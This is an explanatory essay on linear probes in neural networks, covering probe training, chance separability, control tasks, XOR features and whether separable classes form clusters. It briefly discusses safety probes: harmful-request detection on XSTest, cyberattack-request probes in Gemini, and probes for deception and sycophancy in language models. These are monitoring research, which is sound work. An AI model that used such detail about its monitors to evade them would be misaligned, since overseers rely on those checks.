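# What linear probes show about how a neural network arranges classes

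## What is a linear probe, and what is claimed about its directions?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to find out what information that activity carries. The network stays fixed during this training. The classifier only takes a weighted sum of the activity and compares it with a threshold, so any information it finds must already be present in a fairly accessible form. Google DeepMind also runs probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probes add little computation there because the model computes the activity anyway.

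Many researchers also use a trained probe to describe the network's geometry. They infer from the classifier's success how the network arranges classes of inputs in space, and from its weights where each class lies. Whether those inferences hold depends on exactly what a few ordinary words mean.

### How researchers train and score a probe

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, and each layer produces a list of numbers. In a language model, each layer produces one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word). The list for a given input, at a given layer and position, is called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines four language models, with d ranging from 3,584 to 5,120. Lengths, angles and averages in these spaces follow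 the same formulas as in two dimensions.

Probing starts with labelled activations. To build a probe for harmful requests, Tsatsos used XSTest, a public test set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos fed each prompt to a model, recorded the activations after a chosen layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens, which gave 450 labelled points.

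The probe has a weight vector w, which is a list of d numbers, and a bias b, which is a single number. To score an activation x, it multiplies each number in x by the matching weight, adds up the products, and then adds b, which is written w·x + b. A positive score means "unsafe" and a negative one means "safe". Logistic regression, the usual method for fitting the probe, converts the score into a probability and looks for the w and b that make the correct labels as probable as possible. It normally also penalises large weights, which is called regularisation. Before fitting, Tsatsos standardised the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate would dominate merely because its values are large. The resulting w refers to the rescaled coordinates, so it needs converting before it can be compared with a direction in the original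 ones.

The last step is to test the probe on examples left out of training. With thousands of weights and only a few hundred prompts, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training set. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups, keeping each kind of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart. He trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. He chose the layer using only the seven training groups, so the test group did not influence that choice either.

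### One picture in two dimensions

Suppose a network computed only two numbers per sentence, and someone ran twelve sentences through it, four each about cooking, sport and law. The cooking sentences land one unit to the left of, right of, above and below (4, 5). The sport sentences are arranged the same way around (3, 0), and the law sentences around (−1, 2). These three centers are the class means, the average activation for each class.

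A probe for cooking might have w = (3, 4) and b = −20. It would give the sentence at (4, 4) the score 12 + 16 − 20 = 8. The points where the score is zero form a straight line through (0, 5) and (4, 2). In three dimensions they would form a plane, and in d dimensions a hyperplane, which is a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. The weight vector is perpendicular to this surface. In the example, the step along the line from (0, 5) to (4, 2) is (4, −3), and its dot product with w is 12 − 12 = 0.

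Dividing a score by the length of w gives the distance from the hyperplane. Since w has length 5, the sentence at (4, 4) lies 8/5 = 1.6 from the line. Doubling both w and b would double every score but leave the line where it is, which is why people speak of a probe direction and often ignore the vector's length. Moving a sentence parallel to the line doesn't change its score, so a sentence moved from (4, 4) to (8, 1) still scores 8.

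All four cooking sentences score at least 8, and the other eight score −7 or lower. Cooking is therefore linearly separable from the rest, meaning that some hyperplane divides the two groups without error. The points on each side can be arranged in any way. A cluster, by contrast, is a group of points that lie closer to each other than to other groups, with a sparse gap between. The twelve sentences also happen to form clusters by topic, since those on the same topic are at most 2 apart and those on different topics are at least about 2.8 apart.

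The cooking probe is one-vs-rest, meaning that it separates one class from all the others pooled together. Covering three topics this way takes three probes. A softmax probe handles the topics jointly, with a weight vector and a bias for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. (The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum.) Suppose the weight vectors are (4, 5) for cooking, (3, 0) for sport and (−1, 2) for law, with biases −20.5, −4.5 and −2.5. The sentence at (4, 4) then scores 15.5 for cooking, 7.5 for sport and 1.5 for law. The cooking and sport scores are equal along the line x₁ + 5x₂ = 16, which is the boundary between those two classes. This line is perpendicular to (1, 5), the difference between the cooking and sport vectors, but not to either vector itself.

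The mean difference for a class is its average activation minus the average of all other examples. Sport and law sentences together average (1, 1), though no sentence lies at that point, so the mean difference for cooking is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). This equals the weight vector of the cooking probe above. The numbers were chosen to make the two match because the claim discussed below describes this arrangement.

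Some researchers skip the fitting and use the mean difference as the weight vector. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), for example, the probe is the mean activation of grammatical sentences minus the mean activation of ungrammatical ones, and it classifies a sentence as grammatical when the sentence's activation has a positive dot product with that vector. The weight vector of such a probe equals the mean difference by definition, but whether the two are equal in a probe trained with a method such as logistic regression is an empirical question.

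A class mean gives the position of a class but not its spread. The spread is described by the within-class covariance, a matrix of how activations vary and co-vary around the mean of their own class. In the picture, each topic has a variance of 0.5 along both axes and a covariance of zero between them, so its cloud is equally wide in every direction. If sentences with a high first number also tended to have a high second number, the covariance would be positive and each cloud would stretch along a diagonal. The within-class covariance differs from the covariance of all the activations taken together, which also includes the differences between classes. Along the first axis, the variance of all twelve points is about 5.2, compared with 0.5 within each topic. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), on how models represent the ranking of conflicting instructions, sets up its probes using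 the class means and a within-class covariance pooled over the classes.

### What the first probes measured

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, traces the method to 2015 work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words). The name and the standard form for image networks come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016).

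Alain and Bengio proposed that a deep network gradually puts information into a form that a linear classifier can use. They were explaining why a linear classifier performs well as the last layer of an image classifier but badly on raw pixels, even though the layers in between can't add information about the input. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it can only preserve or lose information. To observe the gradual change, they attached a softmax probe to layer after layer and trained each probe to predict the image's class, without letting the probes affect the network's own training. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many different locations. Linear probes are also practical to train, since fitting one with the usual loss is a convex problem and can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

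In ResNet-50, an image network with a thousand output classes, the probes' error on validation images fell almost continuously, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block probed. On the much easier task of recognising handwritten digits, even the layers of a network with random, untrained weights reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. In another experiment, a shortcut connection had made a very deep network trainable, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the half of the network that the shortcut skipped.

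In that paper, "linear separability" is a matter of degree, measured by the probe's error or loss, whereas in the strict sense used above, two classes are either separable or not. Alain and Bengio based their conclusions on comparisons of error across layers and did not use the direction of the fitted weight vectors.

Later researchers drew broader conclusions from probe accuracy. Belinkov notes that they have taken high accuracy as a sign of a representation's quality, or of how readable or extractable its information is, often without defining these terms. Some have also taken it to indicate how the network performs its own task. Inferring a representation's geometry from probe accuracy is a similar extension.

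### The claim about geometry

One paper sets out that step compactly. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to read six spatial relations between objects from the activations, 3,072 numbers wide, of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Their larger question was whether language models hold a linear "spatial world model", by which they mean linear representations of physical space and of how objects are arranged in it. In a short passage on probes and the structure of representations, they move from the success of the probes to a description of the space. That description contains four statements, and each can be true or false without settling the others:

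1. Classes that a linear probe can separate form clusters in activation space.
2. The probe's hyperplanes are the decision boundaries between the classes.
3. The weight vector for a class is proportional to the mean difference, that is, to the mean of the class minus the mean of the other classes.
4. The weight vector therefore points toward the region of the space that the class occupies.

The statement about clusters concerns only the activations, and one can check it without training a probe by comparing distances within classes to distances between them. It needs separate evidence because linear separability is defined without reference to distances between points.

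In the statement about boundaries, "decision" could mean the probe's decision or the network's. The statement is true by definition for the probe, because its hyperplane is defined as the place where its answer changes. Applied to the network, the statement means that when an activation crosses the probe's hyperplane, the network's later computation should start to treat the input as a member of a different class. Testing this requires changing activations and observing the output.

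The mathematical claim about how probes learn is that training makes a class's weight vector w proportional to a difference of means: w = c(m − r), where m is the mean of the class, r is the mean of all other examples, and c is a positive number. Whether this holds can depend on the fitting method and on how the examples are spread around the means. For any particular probe, we can check by computing w and m − r and measuring the angle between them.

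The word "therefore" presents the statement about regions as a consequence of this equation. If w is a positive multiple of m − r, then moving from r along w leads to m. In the two-dimensional picture, the step (3, 4) from (1, 1) ends at (4, 5), in the middle of the cooking sentences. Without the equation, one has to ask separately where the direction leads and from which starting point. Tehenan and colleagues also interpret two classes' vectors pointing in opposite directions as a sign that the network places the two relations opposite each other.

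### Why the direction matters

Researchers use linear probes to classify inputs, but they also interpret a probe's weight vector w as the network's representation of a concept, so the direction of w matters as well as the probe's held-out accuracy. This interpretation fits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Tsatsos, for instance, calls the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts the "safety direction".

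If a vector stands for a concept, comparing two vectors seems to compare their concepts. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the cosines between five probe directions for each of three targets (deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations). All five probes for a target are for the same concept, so a cosine well below 1 means that different fitting methods produced different vectors for it. Tsatsos used angles to compare a concept's direction across models. In models made by further training the four base models, the safety direction had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe from the base model still ranked unsafe prompts above safe ones about as well as before. Its score changed by between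 −0.011 and +0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The most demanding use is steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes. Tehenan and colleagues ran steering experiments, and *How Language Models Choose Sides* compares several probe directions by angle and by their effect in steering. Adding the full mean difference to every example outside a class moves their average exactly onto the class mean. Adding a vector that separates the classes equally well but points in a different direction also raises the probe's score, but it can move the activations to a different part of the space.

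## What does high probe accuracy show about separability?

The claim about geometry applies to classes that a linear probe can separate, and the evidence for separability is usually the probe's accuracy. If a probe makes no errors on its training examples, some hyperplane separates those examples by class. High accuracy on held-out examples shows that the same hyperplane also correctly classifies most new inputs of the same kind. The whole distribution is separable only if some hyperplane correctly classifies every input the distribution can produce, which no finite test can establish.

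Suppose the activations are one-dimensional and two classes follow normal distributions with means of −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Both distributions extend over the entire line, so no threshold completely separates the classes. A threshold at zero still classifies 99.87% of examples correctly, and a test on 100 fresh examples has an 87% chance of showing no errors. Even if a probe makes no errors on 1,000 independent test examples, a true error rate of up to 0.3% is compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

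Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose a definition that allows for this. Under it, a model represents a feature linearly at a given layer if some linear map of the activations predicts the feature with an average loss no greater than a stated tolerance, over a stated distribution of inputs. If the loss counts errors, the tolerance sets a minimum accuracy. The definition does not require strict separability, and a feature can meet it for one set of inputs but not for another.

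### How often a hyperplane can fit random labels

Zero training error is weak evidence because in a space with thousands of dimensions it often comes for free. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how many points a family of decision surfaces can be expected to separate. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one by tossing a coin, which gives 2^N possible labellings. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane (in a plane, no three on a line). The number of labellings that a hyperplane with a bias can separate is then twice the number of ways to choose at most d items from N − 1. Dividing by 2^N gives

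P(separable) = P(Binomial(N − 1, ½) ≤ d),

which is the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula for the number of separable labellings by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates a labelling of the existing points can pass through the new point, a tiny shift can put that point on either side, so the labelling can be extended in two ways. Otherwise it can be extended in only one way. Forcing a hyperplane through a fixed point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings with two extensions equals the number of separable labellings of the old points in d − 1 dimensions. The count for N + 1 points in d dimensions is therefore the count for N points in d dimensions plus the count for N points in d − 1. The binomial coefficients in the formula come from this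 addition rule, which also generates Pascal's triangle. Orhan's hyperplanes all pass through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every activation allows for a bias, and d + 1 then replaces d in his formula.

With up to d + 1 points, every labelling is separable. For the four corners of a square, the formula gives a probability of 7/8, or 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label. The probability falls to exactly one half at N = 2(d + 1), which matches Cover's separating capacity of two points per degree of freedom.

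Llama-3.2-3B, the model that Tehenan and colleagues probed, has d = 3,072, so random labels have a 50% chance of being separable at 6,146 examples. With 5,000 examples, the expected number of heads is about 2,500, with a standard deviation of 35. The limit of 3,072 is 16 standard deviations above that, so random labels are almost certain to be separable. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 38 standard deviations below the expected number, and the probability is less than one in 10^300. Most of the drop happens between 6,000 examples, where the probability is 97%, and 6,300, where it is under 3%.

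Tsatsos's 450 prompts are far below the halfway point for all of his models. If the prompts' activations are in general position, a hyperplane could separate them under any labelling, including a random one.

Cover's formula gives every labelling equal weight, and most labellings divide the points roughly in half. Small classes are easier to separate. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) proves, for a broad set of distributions, that in high dimension every point in a random sample is very likely to be linearly separable from the rest, even when the sample size grows exponentially with the dimension. A one-vs-rest probe for a class with only a few examples can therefore reach zero training error on far larger datasets than Cover's formula suggests.

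### Perfect accuracy on six spatial relations

Tehenan and colleagues generated sentences from the template "The [object] is [relation] the [object]", where the relation is above, below, to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind. The objects come from a list of 61 household nouns, such as "cup" and "table" ("lamp" is listed twice). They put 90% of the nouns in a training set and the other 10% in a test set, so that the test sentences would contain only unfamiliar objects. The probes used the activation at the last token of the second object, just before the full stop. Linear probes had an accuracy of 1.00 at layers 8, 16 and 24. A separate analysis covered all layers and four of the relations, using 10,000 sentences.

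Tehenan and colleagues acknowledge that such high accuracy raises the risk of overfitting, but argue that the simplicity of linear probes reduces it. By Cover's count, however, a linear probe on 3,072 numbers can fit almost any labelling of 5,000 points in general position, so its simplicity offers little protection here. The split by noun offers much better protection, because a probe that had only fitted accidents of the training sentences would be right about one time in six on new objects if the relations are equally common. But the test set is small. Its six nouns form 30 ordered pairs, which with six relations give 180 sentences, and these are far from independent because they share the same few words.

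Template sentences are also not in general position. If each activation were the sum of a vector for the first noun, a vector for the relation and a vector for the second noun, then with 60 distinct nouns in each slot and six relations, all the activations would lie in a space of at most 59 + 59 + 5 = 123 dimensions, however many sentences one generated. A random labelling of more than about 248 sentences would then have less than an even chance of being separable. Real activations won't be exact sums like this, but points that share so much structure can only have fewer separable labellings than Cover's count. Chance separation is therefore not the main worry with thousands of template sentences.

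The main worry is that a probe could score 1.00 by detecting which relation word the sentence contained, even if the model had no representation of physical space. Every sentence labelled "above" contains the word "above", a couple of tokens before the place where Tehenan and colleagues read the activation, and language models routinely carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The split by noun doesn't prevent this because the same six relation words appear in training and testing.

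Other sentences could help show whether the probe detects the spatial relation or only the word "above". "The table is under the cup" describes the same arrangement as "The cup is above the table" without using that word. A prompt could also place a book above a cup and the cup above a table, leaving the model to infer the book's position relative to the table. If a probe trained on the template still gave the right relation in such cases, its success would be harder to explain by the word alone.

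### Random labels as a control

Control tasks are a standard way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from recognising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence. The real task has 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping the overall frequency of each tag about the same, and used it wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be tagged as an adverb, for example. These labels carry no grammatical information, so a probe can predict them on new sentences only if it has memorised each word's tag and can recognise the word.

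Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer, which apply a non-linear function between two sets of weights. They also tested versions of each kind restricted to ten internal dimensions.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
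| Linear, ten dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer, ten units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but their accuracy on random tags differs by nearly 29 percentage points. Even the ordinary linear probe predicted the random tag correctly for 71.2% of words. A probe can therefore have high held-out accuracy on a property that the model could not have learned, as long as the property depends on something the activations preserve, which here is the word's identity.

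Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that this may explain its small lead in accuracy. On a version of the network with untrained context layers, the linear probe's selectivity was only 20.6, but its accuracy was still 96.3%, so accuracy alone would suggest that training those layers hardly mattered.

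*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language by giving each word one fixed random tag, which may make the task fairly trivial. Hewitt and Liang had reasoned that only the probe could learn random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by repeating a control task on a model with random weights. Accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. Control tasks are still used. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This overstates what selectivity shows if the control score also varies with the representation.

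Tehenan and colleagues report no control task, and the usual design would not have helped them much. In their template, the relation label is already a fixed function of one word or phrase, as in a control task. If the six labels were randomly reassigned among the six relation phrases, a linear probe would presumably score 1.00 again, giving a selectivity of zero. The model might still represent space, but this result would show that accuracy on these sentences can't distinguish such a representation from a record of which phrase appeared.

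### Linearly readable labels that nobody expected

Linear probes can also recover labels that, unlike word identity, seem to have no use for a language model. The clearest cases involve XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If the two conditions are the axes of a plane, their four combinations are the corners of a square, and XOR and its negation are the only labellings of those corners that no straight line can separate.

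One experiment tested this on LLaMA-2-13B, an older language model from Meta, with 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and their 1,500 negations. Half of the statements, each with its negation, began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". The label was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation", a combination with no natural meaning. Linear probes on layer 14 classified this XOR, and those of other unrelated pairs of features, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. About 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions would be separable under any labelling if they were in general position, so zero training error would have been uninformative, but the accuracy on held-out statements was surprising.

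Raising one corner of the flat square slightly is enough to make XOR separable. Suppose the four combinations lie at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.1). A probe with w = (1, 1, −20) and b = −0.5 gives them the scores −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, whose signs match XOR. The points lie only 0.025 from the hyperplane, whereas a probe for the first condition alone can keep them 0.5 away. Noise of more than a few hundredths along the third axis would therefore start to make the XOR probe fail, but would leave the probe for the first condition almost unaffected.

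There are competing explanations for the extra height in a real model. Large non-linear networks may mix their inputs so thoroughly that almost any combination of conditions happens to have a direction that tracks it. The experimenter tested this by shuffling the weights within each part of LLaMA-2-13B, which erases what the model learned but preserves many statistical properties of the weights, and concluded that random mixing was not the explanation. Another possibility is interference, where some of the same components help to compute both conditions. The model may then represent one condition slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can use the difference. A probe might also combine many weak signals from useful features that happen to correlate with "both conditions hold". Finally, the model may compute many combinations early on because it hasn't yet computed which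 ones later layers will need.

The evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that the XORs are faint. In a principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them, negation appeared on the first component and the speaker's name on the third, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onward. Probes also don't recover XORs equally well in every model. In a rough replication on another model, probes identified the speaker and the sentiment of a product review with over 90% accuracy each, but their XOR with 75% at most.

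Faint directions of this kind can still affect how well a probe works on new data. Let a and b be two conditions, each equal to 1 or −1, so that the product ab is their XOR with the sign reversed. Suppose the model represents a and ab along perpendicular directions of equal size, and all the training examples have b = 1. Then ab always equals a in training, and a probe for a will weight both directions equally. Its score is a + ab, which equals 2a on the training data. On new data with b = −1, the two terms cancel and the probe does no better than chance. If the ab direction is only a tenth as large, a probe that weights each direction by its size has the score a + 0.01ab, and changing b barely changes the score.

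On LLaMA-2-13B, a probe for whether a statement was true generalized well from "Alice:" statements to "Bob:" statements, but less well from plain statements to negated ones. High accuracy on held-out data from one setting therefore doesn't guarantee that the same hyperplane separates the classes in another.

### One Othello board with two sets of labels

Low accuracy depends just as much on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. The model's only input is the sequence of moves, and the researchers wanted to know whether it keeps track of the board. Linear probes that labelled each disc black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer.

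The two sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. So colour is the XOR of ownership and turn (or its opposite, depending on how one codes them). A linear probe could read ownership almost perfectly but couldn't read colour reliably, which is further evidence against the idea that models make every XOR linearly available. A researcher who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the model has no linear representation of the board.

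Earlier work on Othello-GPT used non-linear probes to recover whether each disc was black or white. If ownership and turn are both readable from the activations, the probe's hidden layer can combine them to work out the colour, even if no single direction represents it. Success with a non-linear probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not how much of the computation the probe did. A linear probe can compute less itself, although Hewitt and Liang's 71.2% accuracy on random tags shows that it can still memorise a good deal.

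Non-linear probes remain useful when a linear rule may not be able to detect the property. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word another word grammatically depends on. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. But the probe with the hidden layer scored even higher on the random control task, at 93.0%, so its 3.3-point advantage may partly reflect a greater ability to memorise.

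Tehenan and colleagues also compared linear and non-linear probes, reasoning that a much higher score for the non-linear probe would point to a non-linear representation. Instead, both scored 1.00 at layers 8 and 16, and at layer 24 the linear probe scored 1.00 and the non-linear probe 0.97. A non-linear probe with a suitable hidden layer can imitate any linear rule, so its lower score at layer 24 probably comes from how it was trained. The comparison supports the view that a linear rule is enough to recover the relation label from these sentences, whether that label reflects a spatial arrangement or only the word that names it.

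## Do linearly separable classes form clusters?

Linear separability and clustering don't imply each other, as two-dimensional examples can show. Tehenan and colleagues, however, infer from successful probing that the classes are both linearly separable and clustered.

### Separable classes without clusters

Linearly separable classes don't have to form clusters. For example, points could be spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, each labelled "left" or "right" according to its side of the vertical diameter. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 would classify every point correctly. But the disc has no gap anywhere, and a point next to the diameter has about as many close neighbours in the other class as in its own.

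A clustering algorithm groups points without using their labels. Two-cluster k-means, for example, looks for the two centers that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest center. On the disc, it can cut along any diameter equally well. One way to score the result is purity, the share of points that carry the most common label in their cluster. Purity is 100% if the cut is vertical, 50% if it is horizontal, and 75% on average over all angles.

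Linearly separable classes may not form clusters if they are defined by a cut-off on a continuous quantity. For example, if a model represented the year of an event along one direction, a probe could perfectly separate events before 1900 from later ones even if the activations spread smoothly across the boundary.

A gap between the classes doesn't guarantee that k-means will find them. Suppose two classes fill slabs that both run from x = 0 to x = 100, one with y from 0 to 1 and the other with y from 1.5 to 2.5. The line y = 1.25 separates them. K-means tries to minimize the average squared distance from each point to its nearest center, which is 833 if the points are split by class but only 209 if both slabs are cut in half at x = 50. So k-means cuts across the slabs, and its purity is 50%, the lowest possible for two equal classes. Splitting by class would give the smaller average only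 if the slabs' centers were more than 50 apart.

The slabs meet only half of the definition of a cluster. An empty strip separates them, and an algorithm that looks for gaps in density could find it with enough points. But a point at one end of a slab is 100 units from the far end of its own class and only about 1 unit from the nearest point of the other class.

### Clusters that no hyperplane isolates

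Two finite classes are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls don't overlap. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Suppose one class has four points, one unit to the left of, right of, above and below the origin, and the other has eight points equally spaced on a circle of radius 5. The four central points form a cluster, since they are at most 2 apart and at least 4 from the others. But they lie inside the convex hull of the outer points, so no line can separate the two classes.

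A one-vs-rest probe can also fail when every class is compact. If three tight clusters lie at −5, 0 and 5 on a line, the probe can't separate the middle one from the other two. A softmax probe can still classify all three, for example with the scores −x − 2.5, 0 and x − 2.5. This arrangement would be unusual with few classes in many dimensions. Six sufficiently tight clusters in 3,072 dimensions are each separable from the other five unless one center lies in the convex hull of the others.

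However, networks can learn related arrangements. A 2026 interpretability puzzle used a small network that answered eight yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether a text mentioned food and whether it mentioned a country, each with over 95% accuracy. Linear probes on a hidden layer 64 numbers wide recovered seven of the answers almost perfectly but failed on "country". The probability that the linear probe scored a text mentioning a country higher than one that didn't was 0.487, about the same as a coin toss. With a non-linear probe, it was 0.987.

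The country label depended on distance from the center of the cloud of activations, mostly along one direction, which was close to the weight vector of the food probe (cosine 0.87). Texts about food lay on one side of zero and the others on the opposite side. Texts that mentioned a country lay near zero on both sides, and a linear probe failed because texts without a country lay at both ends. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean also gave chance accuracy (0.495), as expected if the two classes have almost the same mean. The squared position along the food direction predicted the country label with a score of 0.976.

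In that network, the country texts formed a slab across the food direction rather than a compact cluster. The puzzle's solver then trained another network that gave the country label two dimensions of its own. Training rewarded this network for preventing a linear classifier from predicting the label from those dimensions. The country texts formed two clumps with a band of other texts between them. A linear probe scored 0.519 on this network, and a non-linear probe scored 0.974.

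### Why stretching the space matters

Dividing every x-coordinate in the slab example by 100 turns the slabs into two unit squares with a gap of 0.5 between them, and k-means then recovers the classes with 100% purity. The line y = 1.25 still separates the classes. Rescaling changes the distances between points, and therefore the clusters k-means finds, but the classes remain linearly separable.

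Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove a general version of this. Their measure takes a target class A and a competing class B, and considers every half-space (everything on one side of a hyperplane, including the hyperplane itself) that contains all of A. If m is the smallest number of B's points that such a half-space can contain, the measure is

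s(A, B) = 1 − m/|A|,

where |A| is the number of points in A. It equals 1 exactly when the classes are linearly separable. In the example with four central points and eight outer ones, any half-plane that contains the central points also contains at least four outer points, so the measure for the central class is 1 − 4/4 = 0. Any half-plane that contains all the outer points must contain all four central ones, so the measure for the outer class is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The two values differ, which is why the measure is called directional.

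The theorem is that s doesn't change under an injective affine map. Such a map can rotate, stretch, shear and shift the points, or place them in a larger space, but it never sends two different points to the same place. The proof matches each half-space before the map to one afterwards that contains the same examples, although the weight vector generally changes.

Wei and colleagues checked this in a vision transformer, an image network built from the same kind of layers as a language model. They found boundaries for 200 image classes and carried them through the network's linear maps in both directions. This changed which side of a boundary an image was on in only 84 of 7.2 billion cases. The non-linear step after each map can change separability. In the first block of the fully trained network, they confirmed exact separability for 7 classes before that step and 177 after it. These counts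 are lower bounds because their search can miss a separating hyperplane.

Separability therefore can't imply any property that an injective affine map can destroy, and the slabs show that such a map can destroy a class's compactness relative to other classes. This matters in practice because researchers choose the coordinates in which they measure distance. Standardising each coordinate, as Tsatsos did before fitting his probes, is an injective affine map as long as no coordinate is constant. It can change the output of k-means, but it leaves every separable labelling separable. The theorem doesn't cover attention, or normalisation whose scale depends on the individual input, so separability can change across those parts of a network.

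### Probes and density peaks in image networks

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) directly compared probe accuracy with clustering. It used 90,000 photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, and tested networks including a vision transformer and ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers.

His clustering method looks for peaks in the density of the activations. It estimates the density around each image from the distance to its 30th-nearest neighbour, or from a neighbourhood whose size adapts to the data. An image with a higher density than its neighbours is a possible peak, and the method puts every other image in the same group as its nearest neighbour with a higher density. If the dip between two peaks is small enough that it could be due to sampling chance, the method merges them.

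Doimo compared the groups with the labels using the adjusted Rand index. This counts the pairs of images that are together in both groupings or apart in both, then corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

In ResNet152, the accuracy of linear probes for the 300 classes rose almost steadily from layer to layer. The index for the same classes stayed at zero until layer 142, then climbed to 0.55 within the last few layers. At layer 34 the activations had a single density peak, and at layer 142 two large peaks still held 97% of the images, one mostly animals and the other mostly objects. So for most of the network's depth, the classes became easier to separate linearly without any sign of 300 groups in the density. Doimo points out that a probe is trained with the labels, so it can divide the data even when the density is uniform, as on the disc.

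The comparison is approximate for ResNet152, because the probes received activations averaged over image positions. In the vision transformer, the probes and the clustering used the same 1,024 numbers. The index for the 300 classes began to rise at about block 13 of 24, and probe accuracy levelled off at about block 18. Clusters appeared earlier in the transformer than in ResNet152, but probe accuracy again rose first.

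Probe accuracy can also stay high after the clusters for a label disappear. In ResNet152, probe accuracy for animals against objects levelled off around layer 124. The index for this division reached 0.22 by layer 142, then fell to zero as the two large peaks broke up into peaks for individual classes. Animals and objects were still easy to separate, but each group now consisted of many clusters.

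Images of the same class can also become near neighbours before they form a peak of their own. At layer 148, on average, half of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its class, but the index was only 0.12. The pattern is clearer in Image GPT, a network trained to generate images without class labels. At layer 20, 35% of an image's nearest neighbours shared its class, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance, but the index was essentially zero at every layer.

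Classes form clusters in ResNet152's late layers because its training objective favors pulling each class together in the last layer. The extreme form of this clustering is called neural collapse. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which does not directly favor grouping sentences by a label that a researcher chooses later.

### Eleven language models and their "linearly separable clusters"

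In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) report that texts from different scientific fields form "linearly separable clusters" in language models. They ran up to 20,000 abstracts from each of six fields through 11 models and recorded the activation at the last token. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose hyperplane is chosen to have the widest margin. They set the penalty for errors extremely high and counted a pair as separable if the classifier made no errors.

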